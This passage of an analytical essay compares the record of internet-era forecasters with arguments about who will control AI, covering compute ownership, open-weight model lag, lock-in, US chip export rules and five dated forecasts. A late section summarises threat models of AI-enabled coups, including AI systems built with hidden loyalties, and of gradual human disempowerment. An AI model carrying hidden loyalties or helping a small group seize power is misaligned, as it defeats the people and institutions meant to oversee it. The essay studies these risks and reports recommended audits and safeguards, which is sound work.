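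Tetlock later studied people who did give probabilities and learn their scores. His team, the Good Judgment Project, took part in large forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the rest. They were also more open-minded, had training in probability, worked in teams and updated their forecasts more often. People can adopt most of these practices whatever they think about technology.

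### A bet on collapse

Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian who had smashed computers with a sledgehammer in public, made one of the most precise pessimistic forecasts of the 1990s. He had written that industrial society would collapse within "a few decades". According to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's 25-year bet with a neo-Luddite has been decided* (2021), he had never given a date until Kevin Kelly asked for one while interviewing him for *Wired* on March 6, 1995. Sale chose 2020, and Kelly proposed a $1,000 bet.

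Sale named three signs of collapse, which the Elon/Pew Predictions Database quotes. First, the dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless. Second, the poor would rebel within rich countries, and poor countries would rise against rich ones. Third, environmental disasters would make places such as Australia unlivable. Kelly bet that the world would not be "even close" to a convergence of all three.

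Bill Patrick, who had edited books by both Kelly and Sale, judged their bet on December 31, 2020. *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) reprints his decision. Patrick decided the environmental question in Sale's favor, citing fires, floods and the warmest year on record. He decided the economic question in Kelly's favor because the main currencies were sound and share prices were high. He called the conflict between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale. But the bet's wording required all three disasters to converge for Sale to win, so Patrick ruled for Kelly and called the result "a squeaker".

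Sale refused to accept the result. In a passage quoted in *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (Rad Geek, 2021), he argued that the world was much closer to his prediction than before. Part of the trouble was the word "close", which Kelly later called a poor choice for a bet because it is arbitrary. Even so, the forecast was clear enough to be judged wrong. It had a date, three signs and a judge, which none of the net critics' eight forecasts had.

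Sale had also made his task harder by naming three disasters. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be only about 51%. He presumably expected one to cause the others, which would raise the figure, but he never gave odds.

Winning the bet does not prove that Kelly was a good forecaster, because betting against the end of civilisation within 25 years is usually safe. Luu makes the same point about the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the cautious side against people with extreme views. In the same interview, Kelly made a riskier prediction, that technology was becoming decentralised (Elon University has the passage). The concentration of search, phones and online retail counts against it. In *Has Tech Destroyed Society*, Levy (2021) adds that Kelly had not allowed for technology companies' reckless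 use of power, a danger the bet did not cover.

### Did pessimism just happen to fit?

The net critics were the most pessimistic group, but they had no hits, three partial hits and four misses, a slightly worse record than the industry optimists. This is evidence against the objection that method made no difference, and that any pessimist would have seemed right because the internet turned out badly in several ways.

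A better test divides the 25 forecasts by what they predicted. Fourteen predicted that large organisations would gain control or ordinary people would lose out, and the other 11 predicted that power or prosperity would spread. The first group includes two forecasts by optimists, Kelly's on winner-take-most markets and O'Reilly's on data. The second includes one by the critics Barbrook and Cameron, that skilled workers would keep control of their work.

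| What the forecast expected | At least partly right, from a specific mechanism | At least partly right, from another method |
|---|---|---|
| Control concentrates, or people lose out | 8 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Power or prosperity spreads | 1 of 5 | 1 of 6 |

The sceptic is partly right, because forecasters' accuracy depended more on what they predicted than on how they reasoned. Among those who expected power to spread out, the ones who described a mechanism did about as badly as the ones who didn't.

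However, pessimism alone was not enough to predict who would gain or how. McChesney and Schiller, Besser, and Winner (on jobs) all made gloomy forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Kelly and O'Reilly were optimists, but they came to expect concentration, apparently because they had thought about how networks and databases grow. Luu looked informally at well-known pessimists outside this period and found them no more accurate than optimists. For example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

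The four misses in the mechanism row share an error. Johnson and Post, May, and Malone and Laubacher all described a real mechanism, then assumed that the people it threatened would do nothing or that it would help only one side. Lessig asked who would pay to rewrite the software that hid where people were, and Agre noticed that networks also made employees cheaper to manage. Lessig and Agre may have forecast better because they asked how the losers would respond and who else could use the same tool, though this pattern comes from a handful of cases and is easy to see only in hindsight.

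## What the record suggests about power over AI

Gilder foresaw what home computers would be able to do, but not who would control the network they used. Being right about how fast a technology will advance doesn't guarantee being right about who will gain power from it, or vice versa. Most of the AI forecasts checked so far are about how fast the technology will advance.

### Most forecasters expected AI to advance more slowly

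In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. AI experts expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. Todd thinks someone who took "six months" from a company leader to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

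| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
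| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his low numbers. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

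Todd's results on the speed of AI progress contradict the simple lesson that the internet's history seems to offer, which is to distrust people with something to sell. They fit better with the record of insiders such as O'Reilly and Lynch, who were all at least partly right. Company leaders also have the advantage of seeing models before anyone else does. But Todd hardly tested forecasts of who gains, and a company leader who is right about next year's test scores can still be as wrong about that as Gates was about middlemen's fees.

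A second simple lesson, to stay close to the long-run trend, is no more reliable. It would have helped Schwartz and Leyden, who forecast much faster growth than the past record supported, but not the many AI forecasters who wrongly doubted that a recent acceleration would continue.

Todd's evidence has limits too. The forecasts about mathematics, software and revenue all depended on how fast the same models improved, so missing all of them is closer to one mistake than five. Anyone who had answered "faster" to every question would now look like a very good forecaster. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on growth or employment by now, since Todd finds none.

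The speed of AI development affects power indirectly, because it leaves opponents and regulators less time to respond. The US search case against Google reached a ruling in 2024 and was still under appeal in late 2026. If a case against an AI company took that long, the market at issue would no longer exist by the time the court decided it.

### Economies of scale and the cost of computing

*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra, makes the best case that AI markets will concentrate. A developer pays to train a model once and can then sell its output to any number of customers, so the largest seller has the lowest training cost per customer. One general model can also do jobs that used to need many separate products, which economists call an economy of scope. Korinek and Vipra describe competition among developers as fierce but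 warn that it might not last if rising costs leave few companies able to pay, or if companies that own chips or popular software favour their own models.

They reasoned from specific mechanisms, as Agre did with payroll systems. The analogy is imperfect because an AI model is much more expensive to run than a payroll program. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between developing models and serving users. Each new customer therefore adds a real cost, which slightly weakens the advantage of size.

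The sums are still far beyond most companies. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports that large technology companies were expected to spend another $745 billion in 2026. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. That is about 11 years of revenue at the company's current rate.

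The research group Epoch AI estimates that five established companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around 25% of the capacity sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

Use is less concentrated than ownership. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 chips.

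| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The top-ranked developer had less than three times as much as the fifth, whereas Google has about 91% of search. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all sell their own AI models.

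Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects much more concentration. He forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI computing by 2028, according to a Chinese news item, 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the two companies to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. He also expects each new generation of chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the last.

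However, taking half of the added computing would not bring the two companies to half of the total. Suppose they use 35 of the world's 100 units of computing, and the world then adds 200 units of newer chips. If they take half of the new units, they will have 135 of 300, or 45%. To pass half of the total, they would need more than 115 of the 200 new units, or about 58%. Patel's forecast therefore depends on their share of new capacity continuing to rise well after 2027.

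### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit what the leading developers can charge, because customers who accept slightly older performance can get it elsewhere. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding the first public closed model to have reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

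Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The other 29 days are the time since then, so a single reading depends a good deal on who released a model most recently. The average lag is steadier, and Epoch AI puts it at four months since January 2026, on a different index of general ability.

The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, where governments worry most about misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reports that the best open model scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

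A delay matters more when the leaders are improving faster. If their ability doubles every *D* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leaders are ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose ability doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to 2.2 months, the factor would rise to 4, even if open models were still only 4.4 months behind. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

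All these figures exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI who fear what their own unreleased models can do. If a company used a model internally for three months before selling it, a public lead of three months would mean an actual lead of six. Only the public lead matters to customers, but the private lead matters more to anyone worried about what a company could do with its best model.

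### Network effects and lock-in

Most people joined Facebook because other people were on it, but a chatbot answers a question equally well whether or not the user's friends have accounts. Chatbots do have indirect network effects, since users supply data that can improve a model and popular models attract outside developers. These effects have not protected the leader so far.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end of that year, and reportedly to $65 billion by July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion at that point. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT earlier and had hundreds of millions of users, but Anthropic, a smaller company, still overtook it within months. By November OpenAI had reached about $70 billion, according to Parekh's figures, compared with Anthropic's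 $81 billion.

The leading companies' models are also close in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model were tied for the top score on Epoch AI's index, and that Google was closer to the front than at any time since February. This may not last, since several search engines also competed closely in the late 1990s before Google came to dominate.

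Lock-in is harder to judge. A programmer whose software sends text to one company's model can often switch to another company's by changing a few lines of code, and many seem willing to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled in March. They add that investors now fear models will become a commodity. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

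Personal agents, however, may become hard to replace as people use them. Online platforms also seemed easy to leave until users had built up something they would lose, such as a seller's eight years of reviews. An assistant that has processed three years of someone's e-mail and stored their travel preferences would be as hard to replace as those reviews. A business that has rebuilt its procedures around one company's agents would have even more to replace.

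### Distribution and interoperability

Google paid browser and phone makers to make it their default search engine. A company that owns a phone operating system, an office suite or a search page can similarly put its own AI in front of people, as Google has done with the AI summaries above its search results. OpenAI and Anthropic have to reach many of their customers through services that rivals own.

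Large technology companies also own part of the AI developers they compete with. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes these stakes as hedges in case the companies' own models lose. None is a controlling stake, but a company that holds shares in a developer, rents it chips and sells its models can profit from the developer's success in all three ways while competing with it.

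McChesney and Schiller's forecast that the owners of existing infrastructure would win has a better chance with AI than it had with the internet. Google and Facebook could reach nearly everyone over other companies' wires without negotiating for each user. Computing capacity is scarcer, and its owners choose whom to rent it to. But they also have to compete for customers. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

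AI models are more interoperable than social networks were. They take in and produce ordinary language, so one can often replace another without any agreement between their owners. Open weights make users less dependent on the developer, who cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but users still need hardware to run it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill more than a terabyte of fast memory, far more than any home computer has. Open models therefore move some power from developers to whoever owns the chips, which fits Agre's argument about networks that one layer can be decentralised while another is not.

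Agents will also need permission to use other companies' services. If a shop or an e-mail provider can refuse every agent but its own, users will not have much choice, even if good models are available.

### Governments take sides

Barlow's and May's forecasts failed partly because they expected governments not to intervene. With AI, governments have acted early, and the physical equipment is easier to control than information was. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

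In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries to rent advanced chips that they could not legally import (BIS, 2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing to companies based in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is low, equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, while OpenAI was using about 1.7 million.

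The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States. Therefore, an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, so a rule meant for national security may also weaken American developers' main low-cost competitors.

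This looks like an alliance between a state and its largest companies, but the state has not given them everything. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 officials in Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it. Since the government can withhold chips from foreign companies, it can also put pressure on domestic ones.

### Two views that doubt the grander claims

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that people should focus less on how clever AI will become and more on who controls it. Companies that own data centres, customer data and widely used software can profit whether or not their new AI products work well. They can also use talk of imminent superhuman AI, or of a race with China, to win subsidies and resist regulation. Meanwhile, employers and officials use AI on people who have no say in it.

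The great strength of this view is that it does not depend on AI becoming more capable. Like the net critics' method, it starts with who owns what, and it has the same weakness of not identifying which companies will gain. The prediction that "large technology companies will gain" is almost sure to be right about at least one of them, but no one in 2024 could have used it to predict that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI.

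The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting those products adopted across the economy. Adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, since owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to adapt. They also oppose limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

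This is close to how Agre reasoned about institutions, an approach that did well. Todd's finding that AI has not yet had large effects on growth or employment supports it. Revenue growth counts somewhat against it. By You and Bye's count, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rate grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, so at least some organisations are adapting quickly.

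Power over AI could become concentrated even if adoption is slow, because a company's terms can become very hard to refuse while its market still has decades left to grow. Amazon is already powerful in American online retail, although most shopping still happens offline.

### If power no longer depends on people's cooperation

The internet's history is least useful as a guide if AI replaces people on a large scale. Platforms connect groups that need each other, and their owners depend on both groups continuing to use them. Uber can cut drivers' pay only so far before they stop driving. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its employees signed a petition and some resigned. A company that uses AI to drive its cars or write its software is less constrained by the risk that workers will quit or protest.

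Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to attack the parliament building. The paper identifies three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that armies and ministries then adopt. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack.

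Davidson and colleagues reason from specific mechanisms, the method that worked best for internet forecasters who predicted that control would concentrate. May also described real mechanisms, as did Malone and Laubacher, but their forecasts failed because they ignored how other people would respond. Davidson and colleagues do consider responses, and they recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and access to strong AI for several independent bodies instead of one.

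Current evidence is mixed on their third route, exclusive access. It is unlikely for now because three companies are close together at the front and open models are only months behind. Unreleased models make it more likely, and so would AI that speeds up its own development. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the main business plan in Anthropic's investor filing as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it cannot. The internet never worked like this, because having the leading search engine did not let Google invent the next one ten times faster. Mowshowitz also concludes that a special share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that with the employees' support they can overrule the trust meant to oversee it. This shows how few people may be making the decisions, though it does not suggest they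 would misuse the power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence without anyone planning a coup. States listen to people partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need employees and customers. If AI does most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and have little reason to care what voters want. Competition would push each company and state to replace people even if they all disliked the result, and losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to defend their influence in others. For example, companies with more money could buy more political influence and use it to weaken the laws that protect workers.

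This is the most worrying of the five arguments and the hardest to score. Each step describes a mechanism, but together the steps come close to one big idea, that institutions serve people only as long as the institutions need them. All five of the internet forecasts that relied on a big idea failed. Kulveit and colleagues also give no dates, and some history counts against their argument, since rich countries kept paying pensions to people who had stopped working. A defender could answer that pensioners vote, and that elections have so far taken place in countries whose economies and armies needed ordinary people.

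Whether AI can replace workers on that scale is still uncertain. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the organisation.

### Five forecasts to check

Each of the five forecasts below has a date, a measure and a probability, which hardly any of the internet forecasts had. The probabilities are judgements, and if they are sound, about three of the five should come true.

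| No. | Forecast | Measure | Wrong if | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the end of 2028, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still own most AI computing capacity | Epoch AI's data on chip owners | Their combined share is below 65% | 65% |
| 2 | At the end of 2028, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has pulled far ahead of the other | Annualised revenue, from company filings or Epoch AI | Either earns at least twice as much as the other | 65% |
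| 3 | During 2027, open-weight models fall further behind | Raschka's method, averaged over the last day of each quarter | The average delay is 120 days or less | 60% |
| 4 | At the end of 2028, the United States still restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | The November 2026 licence requirement, or an equivalent | The requirement has lapsed, or a court or the government has removed it without a replacement | 70% |
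| 5 | Between 2026 and 2030, workers' share of American income falls | Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income, in official yearly figures | The share falls by less than two percentage points, or rises | 55% |

The first forecast relies on economies of scale and would support AI Now's view if it came true. The five companies' share has been rising, but developers with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend may start buying their own chips, and SpaceX already owns many.

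The second forecast is that the company in second place will still be able to catch up, because network effects are weak. It tests whether the market tips towards one developer, as Korinek and Vipra feared it might. A twofold gap in revenue is quite possible, because OpenAI was earning more than twice as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

Raschka found that several of the main open models since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch, so the third forecast is within the normal range. The forecast assumes the chip rule slows Chinese developers and American ones increasingly use unreleased models in their own research. If open models stay close despite both, exclusive access to powerful AI becomes a less likely route to a coup.

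The fourth is less safe than it looks, because a new administration can abandon the rules. The Biden administration issued rules for a worldwide AI chip licensing system in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them.

The fifth forecast matters most for the argument about cooperation and is the least certain. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies little change in pay's share of income by 2030, while Kulveit and colleagues' implies a fall at some point. That share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so the forecast would count as fully correct only if the share fell most in the industries that use AI most. Even then, the result would show only that owners were receiving more of the income, which voters could still decide to tax.
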